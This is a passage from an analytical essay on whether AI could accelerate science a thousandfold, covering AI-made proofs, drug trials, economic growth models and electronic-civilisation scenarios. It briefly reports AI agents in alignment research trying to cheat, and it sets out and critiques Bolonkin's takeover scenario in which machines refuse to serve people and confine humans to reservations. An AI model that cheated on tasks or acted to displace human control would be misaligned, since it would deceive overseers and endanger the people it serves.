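These results do not suggest that mathematics is running out of easy problems. OpenAI's success rate fell from 45 per cent in an earlier announcement to 9 per cent in October, but Leech and colleagues note that the company had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents, so the October model had far less computing power for each problem, and it may have faced a harder list. A problem that many mathematicians had expected to remain unsolved for years was then solved within six weeks. Half a year is still too short to tell whether the acceleration will last.

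### Whether solved problems are progress

In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, objected to treating such results as the measure of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

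The Riemann proof came two months later and illustrates their point. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They valued the problem mainly because they expected a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Any such ideas are now somewhere in 17 million lines of code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years.

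The opposing view is that a proof is a result no matter who understands it. Hundreds of papers and books had worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and their conclusions no longer depend on an assumption. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and it still relieved patients' headaches. Other AI systems could also use the ideas in a proof that no person has read.

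This reply is convincing for medicine and engineering, where people mostly want something that works, but weaker for pure mathematics, where much of what they want is the explanation. Mathematicians may also come to understand such proofs over time, since Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, and experts had little trouble with the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion".

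The disagreement affects how fast mathematics could ever advance. If progress means proving theorems, a thousandfold acceleration would not require people to read the proofs. If it means human understanding, people's reading and thinking speed limits progress, however good AI becomes. AI could raise that limit by finding shorter proofs and explaining them better, but is very unlikely to raise it a thousandfold.

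### Proofs about software

A proof that a program is secure protects its users even if nobody reads it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, working with a partner company called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

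The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years. Applying that rate to 123 libraries gives a figure of 2,460 person-years that means very little. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that all 8,700 lines of the program do exactly what its specification requires. Many of Claude's proofs may cover much less. For example, one set shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but the programs could still give wrong answers. The seL4 team also spent nine of its 20 person-years on tools and methods, many of which later projects could reuse.

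Nobody has measured the saving in human labour, which would require specialists to prove the same properties of the same libraries with today's tools. Even if each library took a specialist only a month, the total would be about ten years of work, so a hundredfold saving is plausible.

The Riemann proof suggests an even larger figure for writing out proofs in Lean. At 100 checked lines a day, a skilled person would need 170,000 working days to write its 17 million lines, so finishing in six weeks would take about 5,700 people. A person would probably write a much shorter proof, and if it were 20 times shorter, about 280 people would be enough. Both figures measure gains in research labour, since many copies of Claude can write different parts at once. They do not show that any one argument took a thousandth of the usual time.

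### Proteins, drugs and robots

Laboratory science is slower to show gains because researchers have to make and test molecules. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, with evidence of binding for all five targets.

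With an 11 per cent success rate, a laboratory that tests 30 designs has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds, assuming that the designs succeed or fail independently. The search was already short before this result. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson et al., 2023) reported a success rate of 19 per cent with a specialised AI model, about a hundred times the rate of the group's older method on the same targets. Success rates for different targets are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI's result is more notable for using a general-purpose model than for its success rate.

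The hundredfold gain of 2023 is real, but it applies only to finding proteins that bind to a target. A protein that binds may still be toxic, break down in the body or act on a target that turns out not to matter in the disease. Scannell's account of the drug industry suggests that finding molecules was not the main difficulty.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. It went from starting the search for a target to picking a drug candidate in about 18 months, a process that often takes several years. Xu and colleagues tested the drug on 71 patients and published the results in 2025 in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while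 those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but only 18 patients received that dose. AI perhaps made the early stage two or three times as fast, but it did not shorten the 12 weeks of treatment in the trial.

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which tries to make inorganic materials that computers have predicted. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published by its developers in 2023, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, published by Leeman and colleagues in 2024, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. It argued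 that in most cases the software had mistaken a known compound for the predicted one.

A chemistry team at North Carolina State University got a more solid gain by changing the experiment. Most self-driving laboratories that work with liquids let a reaction finish before they measure the product. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), Delgado-Licona and colleagues kept the chemicals flowing, varied the conditions continuously and took measurements throughout. A reaction that used to give one measurement after ten seconds could now give 20, one every half second. They collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. Discoveries may not increase as much, because the reactions themselves went no faster and neighbouring measurements partly repeat one another.

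### The output of whole fields

Scientists are producing more, at least in papers, as would be expected if AI were speeding up science as a whole. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post many of their papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals publish them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to the server's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From October, arXiv limited each person to two papers a month because moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose that month, to 42,152.

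A doubling of papers is weak evidence of faster science, because if AI halves the work of writing a paper, scientists can publish the same findings in twice as many papers. A cap on submissions makes the count even less useful, since the count then partly measures how many people submit papers.

Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. AI seems to draw researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data.

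The threefold difference probably overstates how much AI increases a scientist's output, because ambitious researchers with good funding may both publish more and adopt AI sooner. Most of the papers also predate AI agents, and the study counts older kinds of machine learning as AI. Still, the study suggests how individual scientists could become much more productive while science as a whole gains less. If many scientists move to the same few questions, they will often make the same discoveries, and other questions will get less attention.

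Speed-ups of a hundredfold or more are plausible today in research where a computer can check the work and nothing has to grow, react or heal. This includes writing formal proofs, doing well-defined calculations in theoretical physics and attacking some open problems in mathematics. The laboratory success rate of protein design has improved by a similar factor. No gain of this size is visible in making new materials, in the time a drug takes to reach patients, or in any natural science as a whole. Some effects may be too recent to show. A chemist who started using the best AI of November 2026 on its release day would hardly have finished an experiment by now, let alone published it.

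## The time that experiments, trials and institutions take

If AI made thinking take almost no time, the work that still took as long as before would limit how fast science could go. By Amdahl's law, a year-long project can run ten times faster only if that work takes up no more than 10 per cent of the year, or about five weeks. For a thousandfold speed-up, the limit is 0.1 per cent, or under nine hours.

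### A drug programme, stage by stage

Testing a new drug in people took ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months. Companies also lose time between trials. The IQVIA Institute, which belongs to a company that runs trials for drug makers, put these gaps at about 17 months per programme in its 2025 report and reported in *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) that they had grown by three months. *Trained Immunity*, a medical review, puts the whole process, from choosing a biological target to approval, at 10 to 15 years.

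The table breaks down a 14-year programme with three trials, assuming an average recruitment time for each trial and four years of work before the first. The last two columns are rough guesses.

| Stage | Months now | If thinking were almost free | If the drug also worked extremely well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Safety tests on animals | 12 | 12 | 3 |
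| Recruiting patients | 49 | 49 | 1 |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Treatment, follow-up, analysis and official review | 51 | 45 | 6 |
| Total | 168 | 113 | 12 |
| Speed-up | | 1.5 times | 14 times |

If thinking took no time, the programme would be only 50% faster, because most of the time is spent finding patients and watching what happens to them. The programme in the last column is much faster because a drug with a dramatic effect needs only a small, short trial. Its total matches the estimate of about a year per drug in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who heads Anthropic and used to work in biology, argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. He points out that regulators cleared the first Covid vaccines in nine months.

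If science went a thousand times as fast, the ten years of testing in people would have to fit into less than four days. Patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug for 12 weeks. Even if every other step were instantaneous, a 14-year programme that included those 12 weeks could go at most 61 times as fast. To reach a thousandfold speed-up, doctors would need a sign, visible within hours, that reliably predicted how patients would be doing months later. For drugs against ageing, the sign would have to predict patients' health decades ahead.

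Past improvements in tools did not shorten drug development. *Role of pharmacogenomics in drug discovery and development* reports that a new compound took an average of 7.9 years to get from first synthesis to the market in 1960 and 9 to 12 years by 1990, and attributes the increase to complex trials and rigid regulation.

A long delay doesn't have to mean low output. If companies started a thousand times as many drug programmes, a thousand times as many drugs could arrive each year, a decade or more later. But finding people to test them on would be difficult. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, so a thousandfold increase would mean 79,000 a year. If each successful drug needed 2,000 volunteers, the trials would need 158 million people a year, not counting those who tested drugs that failed.

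Choosing drug candidates perfectly would give about ten times as many approvals from the same number of programmes, since a drug entering its first trial already has about a 10 per cent chance of approval, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. In an early sign of improvement, IQVIA (2026) reports that 75 per cent of AI-assisted drugs at small companies passed their first trial in the latest three-year period. But first trials mainly test safety, and success rates across the industry have stayed about the same.

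### What each science waits for

Waiting times vary greatly between fields. The figures for cells, animals and people fit the ranges Amodei gives, and the others come from typical cases or well-known projects.

| Field | What researchers wait for | Time now | A thousandth of that | Ways to wait less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer to check a very long proof | 1 day | 86 seconds | Check the parts side by side |
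| Simulation | A large program to finish | 1 week | 10 minutes | Faster chips, AI approximations |
| Materials | A sample to react in a furnace | 1 day | 86 seconds | Smaller samples, many furnaces |
| Cell biology | Cells to grow | 2 weeks | 20 minutes | Many cultures side by side |
| Animal studies | A disease or side effect to develop | 6 months | 4 hours | Human tissue grown in the laboratory |
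| Human trials | Patients to join and respond | 3 years | 26 hours | Early signs of success |
| Particle physics | The Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | 14 years | 5 days | Old data, smaller experiments |
| Astronomy | The Rubin Observatory's survey of the sky | 10 years | Under 4 days | Old data, more telescopes |

Running experiments side by side can save a great deal of time. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds stops a cancer cell from dividing, and each test takes two weeks. Testing the compounds one at a time takes up to 38 years. A researcher who mixes half of them together, sees whether the mixture works and keeps halving the group needs ten rounds, or 20 weeks. A laboratory with 1,000 dishes can test every compound at once in two weeks, a thousand times as fast as testing them one at a time, but adding more dishes would not shorten the two weeks. Biologists already test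 compounds in large batches, so they have already made most of this gain.

Miniaturising an experiment mostly saves materials and money. It can also save time, because small samples heat up and mix faster, but a human cell in a tiny droplet still takes about a day to divide.

Replacing an experiment with a calculation can remove the wait. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, some of which used to take years to find in the laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. In fields without such a collection, researchers have to do the slow experiments first. If anyone managed to build an accurate simulation of a human cell, much of cell biology might then run at the speed of computers.

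In particle physics and astronomy, researchers can reanalyse old data quickly, but new data often require new machines. Even if AI could design a collider in an afternoon, builders would still have to dig the tunnel. Astronomers also have to wait for events they can't hasten, such as supernovae, which occur in our galaxy about once a century.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei tried to estimate what AI could do for biology given limits of this kind. He imagined millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compared adding intelligence to adding pilots to an air force, which stops helping once there are no more planes to fly, and listed five things that could limit the benefit of more intelligence in the same way.

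One limit on the speed of science is that cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, already have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also so complex or chaotic that even an extremely intelligent machine could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. Laws, customs and physics also restrict what researchers can do. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

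For biology, he estimates 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about tenfold. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives over half of the field's progress. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or expensive equipment. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which biologists adapted from a bacterial immune system about 25 years after they first came across it.

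That example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA in 1987, showed that it was part of an immune system only in 2007, and developed the editing tool in 2012. They spent much of those 25 years finding out what the DNA did, which took experiments as well as insight. The arithmetic also has a gap. If major discoveries drove exactly half of progress and only they came ten times as fast, biology as a whole would go 5.5 times as fast. Amodei gets closer to ten because he thinks the rest of biology mostly follows from those discoveries.

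He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the second is no faster. A longer period has room for more rounds of experiment. In ten years, a laboratory can do 260 two-week experiments one after another, each building on the last, compared with 26 in one year.

At a thousandfold speed-up, a century of progress would take 37 days, which is enough time for two rounds of cell experiments. Every discovery of that century would have to follow from those two rounds plus whatever AI could work out by reasoning and simulation. A tenfold speed-up of biology requires better ideas and many more experiments at once. The biggest difference at a thousandfold is that biologists would have to stop depending on living things for almost all of their results.

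Critics have questioned Amodei's tenfold estimate from both sides. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that institutions, laws and human failings will slow progress more than Amodei thinks. A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way round most of the bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating tenfold as a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect a thousandfold speed-up, which a single unavoidable bottleneck would prevent.

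### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar speed-up for technology as a whole by a different route, starting from the amount of research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which AI used it about tenfold. Multiplying the two gives 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

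They allow for both kinds of diminishing returns in Jones's equation: new ideas get harder to find, and researchers duplicate each other's work. Fitting a century of progress into a decade then requires a 600-fold rise in research effort, or nearly one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI catches up with people. Over a decade, that is a ten-millionfold rise, which gives over 300 years of progress.

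MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times as fast as human effort, because AI effort rises 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, while human effort rises 4 per cent. This ratio overstates how close a thousandfold acceleration is, because in Jones's equation the pace that research can sustain depends on how often effort doubles. If progress has been steady while human effort doubled about every 18 years, effort that doubles ten times as often can sustain ten times the pace.

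| Growth of research effort | Effort doubles every | Pace it can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 17.7 years | 1 |
| Fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 41 times |
| 25-fold a year | 2.6 months | 82 times |
| About 10¹⁷-fold a year | 6.5 days | 1,000 times |

A sudden jump in research effort could raise the pace for a while. But to sustain a thousandfold speedup, effort would have to double about 12 times as often as in the 25-fold case, even without allowing for slow experiments.

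MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring a 10,000-fold rise in effort instead of roughly 1,000-fold. The extra factor of ten is a guess, but their projections exceed the requirement by so much that a factor of a hundred would not change their conclusion. Extra thinking may stop helping at some point, which would be a more serious problem because no factor would then be large enough.

People who expect such a speed-up have three replies to the objection that experiments, trials and institutions take time. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to work in them. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no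 progress.

The reply about averages works only if fields can advance separately. If half of science goes 1,000 times as fast and the other half only twice as fast, the simple average is 501. But if every advance needs equal amounts of work from both halves, the whole goes only about four times as fast. Real science is somewhere in between, since a theorem needs no laboratory but a new battery needs chemistry, computing and a factory. A century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software would also bring hardly any new medicines.

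The argument for a tenfold speed-up is strong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if AI comes to match human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their figures leave a wide margin for error for a tenfold speed-up, but not for a thousandfold one.

### Slow tasks in the economy

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Machines improve quickly and people slowly, so the tasks that still need people become the "weak links" that hold back everything else. If machines did some of the tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

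(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

where *s* is the share of total costs that those tasks account for and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is 0.5, this is exactly Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the limit even stricter.

| Share of costs automated | Gain if *σ* = 0.5 | Gain if *σ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times |
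| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 19 times |

The first row is their estimate of what would happen if AI did all thinking jobs perfectly. With *σ* at 0.3, a thousandfold gain would require machines to take over all but a ten-millionth of the economy. These figures are on the low side because the formula assumes that workers who lose their jobs stay idle, when in reality many would move to the remaining tasks.

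In the main simulation, machines gradually take over tasks in both research and production, and the resulting ideas speed up automation further. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

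The history of computing supports the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not nearly 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

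The numbers in the simulation are less certain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how quickly tasks were automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half their estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. These figures come from the March 2026 version of their paper, which they marked as preliminary. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was citing 13 per cent growth in 2040 for the fast scenario.

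In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) gives the best reply to the model itself. In the simulation, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. All three omissions make growth in the model slower. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

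Aiming research at bottlenecks is probably the most important of the three for science. If slow animal tests hold back medicine, AI researchers can work on replacing them. Cheap research labour might partly make up for the weak incentives that Scannell described, but each replacement would still need checking against real patients before anyone could rely on it.

Even the fast scenario reaches nothing like a thousandfold acceleration until just before the point where growth becomes infinite, where its equations are least believable. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider even 10 per cent annual growth, five times the usual rate, extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, although they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. Economic growth is an imperfect guide to science, however, because a discovery can be important long before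 anyone makes money from it.

### People and organisations

Many delays in a drug programme have nothing to do with biology. The gaps between trials come partly from late decisions and from staff who aren't ready for the next stage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that delays like these will set the pace at which AI changes society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. Two of them had similarly argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

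A thousandfold acceleration would strain institutions far more than a tenfold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At a thousand times the speed, it would have lasted under 20 minutes. An ethics committee that met once a month would have 83 years' worth of new science, at today's pace, to review at each meeting. People could not supervise such research in any ordinary sense, so they would have to set rules in advance and let machines apply them.

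But organisations can change quickly when they have a strong reason to. The gaps between drug trials fell from 32 months in 2022, after the disruption of the pandemic, to 17 months in the institute's 2025 report. The Covid vaccines went through trials in months because governments paid for factories early and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Kapoor and colleagues themselves criticise people who point to clinical trials as a bottleneck without going on to ask how to make them faster.

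Their argument is also mainly about how AI affects society, and science can advance faster than society changes. An AI system can prove a theorem or simulate a new alloy without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. A company that owned its own computers and automated laboratories could make discoveries much faster than the rest of the world adopted them. Slow institutions are therefore a good reason to expect delays in medicine and other work that needs permission or volunteers, but a weaker reason to expect them in fields where a few people and many machines can do all the work.

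## Whether faster science would produce an electronic civilisation

Science could go much faster while people still owned the laboratories, ran the power stations and decided what to study. Writers who predict an electronic civilisation therefore add premises about what electronic minds would want and could build.

### Bolonkin's argument

The boldest version comes from Bolonkin, whose 1999 article has six main steps:

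1. Systems that can reproduce become the base for more complex systems, as microbes did for plants and plants for animals. Bolonkin calls this a fundamental law of nature.
2. Computers will soon match the power of the human brain.
3. They will then go on improving themselves, and will learn any subject in the few minutes it takes to write it into memory.
4. A higher mind never serves a lower one, just as people do not serve apes.
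5. Nobody can stop this, because countries that hold technology back lose to those that don't, and ageing rulers will want to live for ever as machines.
6. A single electronic being could not survive for long, so such beings will multiply. They will dig up the whole surface of the Earth for minerals and keep a few people in reservations.

The journal did not send contributions of this kind to referees. Bolonkin later took a more hopeful view, in which people would gradually move into machines and benefit from it. Even the 1999 article predicts that most people in rich countries will be able to afford an electronic body and immortality by 2020–2030, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a few people living in reservations.

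### How the premises hold up

Biology has no law of increasing complexity. Some complex organisms evolved from simpler ones, but tapeworms lost their guts, and bacteria are still everywhere. Complex organisms also don't generally replace the simpler ones they depend on; animals never displaced plants, and would starve without them.

Bolonkin's hardware prediction came true early, but without the result he expected. He put the power of a human brain at one teraflop, a trillion calculations a second, and thought that a chip of that power and a body to go with it would cost $1,000 to $5,000. By 2008 a $299 graphics card, used for playing video games, could do a teraflop, but the machines of the time lacked software that could use their power to think. A current server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000 and does 30,000 teraflops at low precision, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*,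 a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. That is about $9 per teraflop. Binder uses a much higher estimate for the brain, 1,000 teraflops, but even that much computing now costs only about $9,000.

He was right that machines can share knowledge quickly, since a company can copy a finished AI model in minutes. But copying only spreads existing knowledge. Training a leading model still takes months, and discovering something new can take as long as the experiment it requires.

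The argument for displacement depends on its weakest step, the claim that a higher mind never serves a lower one. Clever people work for less clever employers, and parents serve their babies. The best reply came five years earlier, when Moravec (1994), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that enslaving a person takes force because people inherit other desires, whereas engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. Worker ants show that evolution can produce such motives too. Engineers could therefore shape what robots want, which apes could not do with people.

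This reply assumes that engineers can reliably give a machine the desires they intend, which they can't yet do. For example, the AI agents that Chen and colleagues set to work on alignment research sometimes tried to cheat. It is therefore quite believable that some higher minds will not serve people, but this weaker premise makes displacement a risk rather than a certainty.

Bolonkin's point about competition is stronger. Binder compares two automated economies that start at the same size, one reinvesting everything it produces and the other only half. If full reinvestment gives a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the first economy is about twice as large as the second after two years. Such competition gives countries a reason to build these machines quickly, and perhaps carelessly, but no reason to want machines that disobey.

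### Moravec's retired humans

Moravec also expected machines to surpass people, but he thought people could live comfortably alongside them. To estimate how much computing power such machines would need, he started with the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the nervous system. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wrote that a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying about ten results a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied the retina figure by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

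His 1994 essay describes four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with minds like those of reptiles, simple mammals, primates and finally people. Once robots do all the work, voters, who are all human, tax the robot companies to pay themselves pensions and lower the retirement age until it reaches birth. Each company's software has a body of law built in, which removes any motive to cheat, and law-abiding companies join forces against any that breaks the law.

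In Moravec's scenario, people who want to become machines may do so, but they must give up their legal rights and leave the Earth. In space they join company divisions whose parent firms have failed. Moravec calls both groups "Exes", and they redesign themselves as they please. The Exes form an electronic civilisation in space, while people still have the Earth.

The plan's weak point is the border between the Earth and space economies. Moravec expects the space economy to develop faster. If the two started equal and the space economy doubled every year while the Earth's doubled every two years, the space economy would be about a thousand times larger after 20 years. People on Earth would then depend on their neighbours' goodwill, or on defences built by much slower companies. Moravec hopes that beings who live for ever will value a reputation for decency. According to The Futurist (1999),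 he was less reassuring about humanity's status in his next book, which compared retired humans to animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

Moravec also described how a person might become a machine. A robot surgeon models the brain one thin layer at a time, checks that the model gives the same signals as the living tissue, and then removes the tissue. The patient can then turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster, so that a month feels like most of a century. Moravec gives no calculation for the thousandfold figure, which describes the patient's experience rather than how fast an experiment would finish.

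### Hanson's copied workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes in detail a society of copied minds. An "em" is a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would. In his scenario, companies scan the brains of about a thousand excellent workers and make enormous numbers of copies, until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. The typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a person, and the economy doubles every few weeks.

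The two figures come from separate arguments. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs as much as a thousand ems at human speed. The extra speed doesn't make work cheaper, but it lets an em finish a 50-year career in 18 days, before the economy changes radically. Slower ems' jobs change in mid-career. Ems running much faster than this have trouble talking across a city. A signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em at a thousand times human speed, and that is about the longest delay a natural conversation allows.

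Hanson bases the doubling time on how long factories today take to produce their own weight in goods and on the historical pattern behind his growth eras. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) puts each era's growth at over a hundred times that of the one before. If the economy now doubles every 15 years, a jump as large as the one from hunting to farming, about 250-fold, would cut the doubling time to about three weeks. A jump of 35 to 60 times, which is more realistic for the industrial era, would cut it to between 13 and 22 weeks.

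Hanson calls it a myth that faster thinking would add much to this growth. The economy speeds up mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines, whereas people take twenty years to grow up. He expects innovation to matter less to ems than it does to us. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, disputes a calculation in which a million emulated researchers, each a hundred times better than average and a million times faster, speed up AI research a hundred-billionfold. Its objection is that extra researchers add less and less. Hanson therefore describes an electronic civilisation without a thousandfold acceleration of science.

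People lose nearly all their jobs in this world but keep their property and live on its returns. Hanson hopes that ems will respect that property because both groups rely on the same laws and courts, so an em who seized human savings would put its own at risk. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), called this argument much weaker than it looks. The speed of the ems weakens it further, because human property rights would have to survive a thousand years of em experience for every calendar year. Hanson accepts that instability in em society would limit how long slow minds, including humans, could expect to live.

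### How far brain copying has got

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which works for the same internal reasons as the brain it copies, from a simulation, which only has to give similar results. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer.

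To build an emulation, researchers have to record a living brain's activity, map its wiring after death and combine the two in a computer model. They make the map by cutting the brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them and tracing every neuron from slice to slice. The table shows how far researchers have got.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Computer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete, about ten times over | Some behaviours, in a simulated body |
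| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Whole cortex, in simplified form |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

The newest fly map covers all 166,000 neurons of a male's central nervous system (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain moving a simulated body, but the model cannot form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). An em that couldn't remember its last task would be of little use as a worker. The model of the mouse cortex needed one of the world's fastest supercomputers (Dueweke, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, 2025).

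The model of the human brain is much cruder than its size suggests. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a team at Fudan University in China ran it on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. The model took ten hours to simulate five minutes. It would have to run 120,000 times faster to reach the speed of Hanson's typical em.

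Recording neurons' activity is further behind than mapping their connections. Nobody has recorded every neuron in an animal's brain at once. Even in the roundworm, the most anyone has recorded is about half the neurons for a few minutes, partly because the worm moves. Without such recordings, researchers have to guess how strong each connection is. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the lack of good experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms, as the main barrier.

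The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the 1980s to about $100 for small animals. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks software will soon take over checking the traced neurons, which would cut the cost of a first mouse map to a few hundred million dollars and that of a first human map to about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

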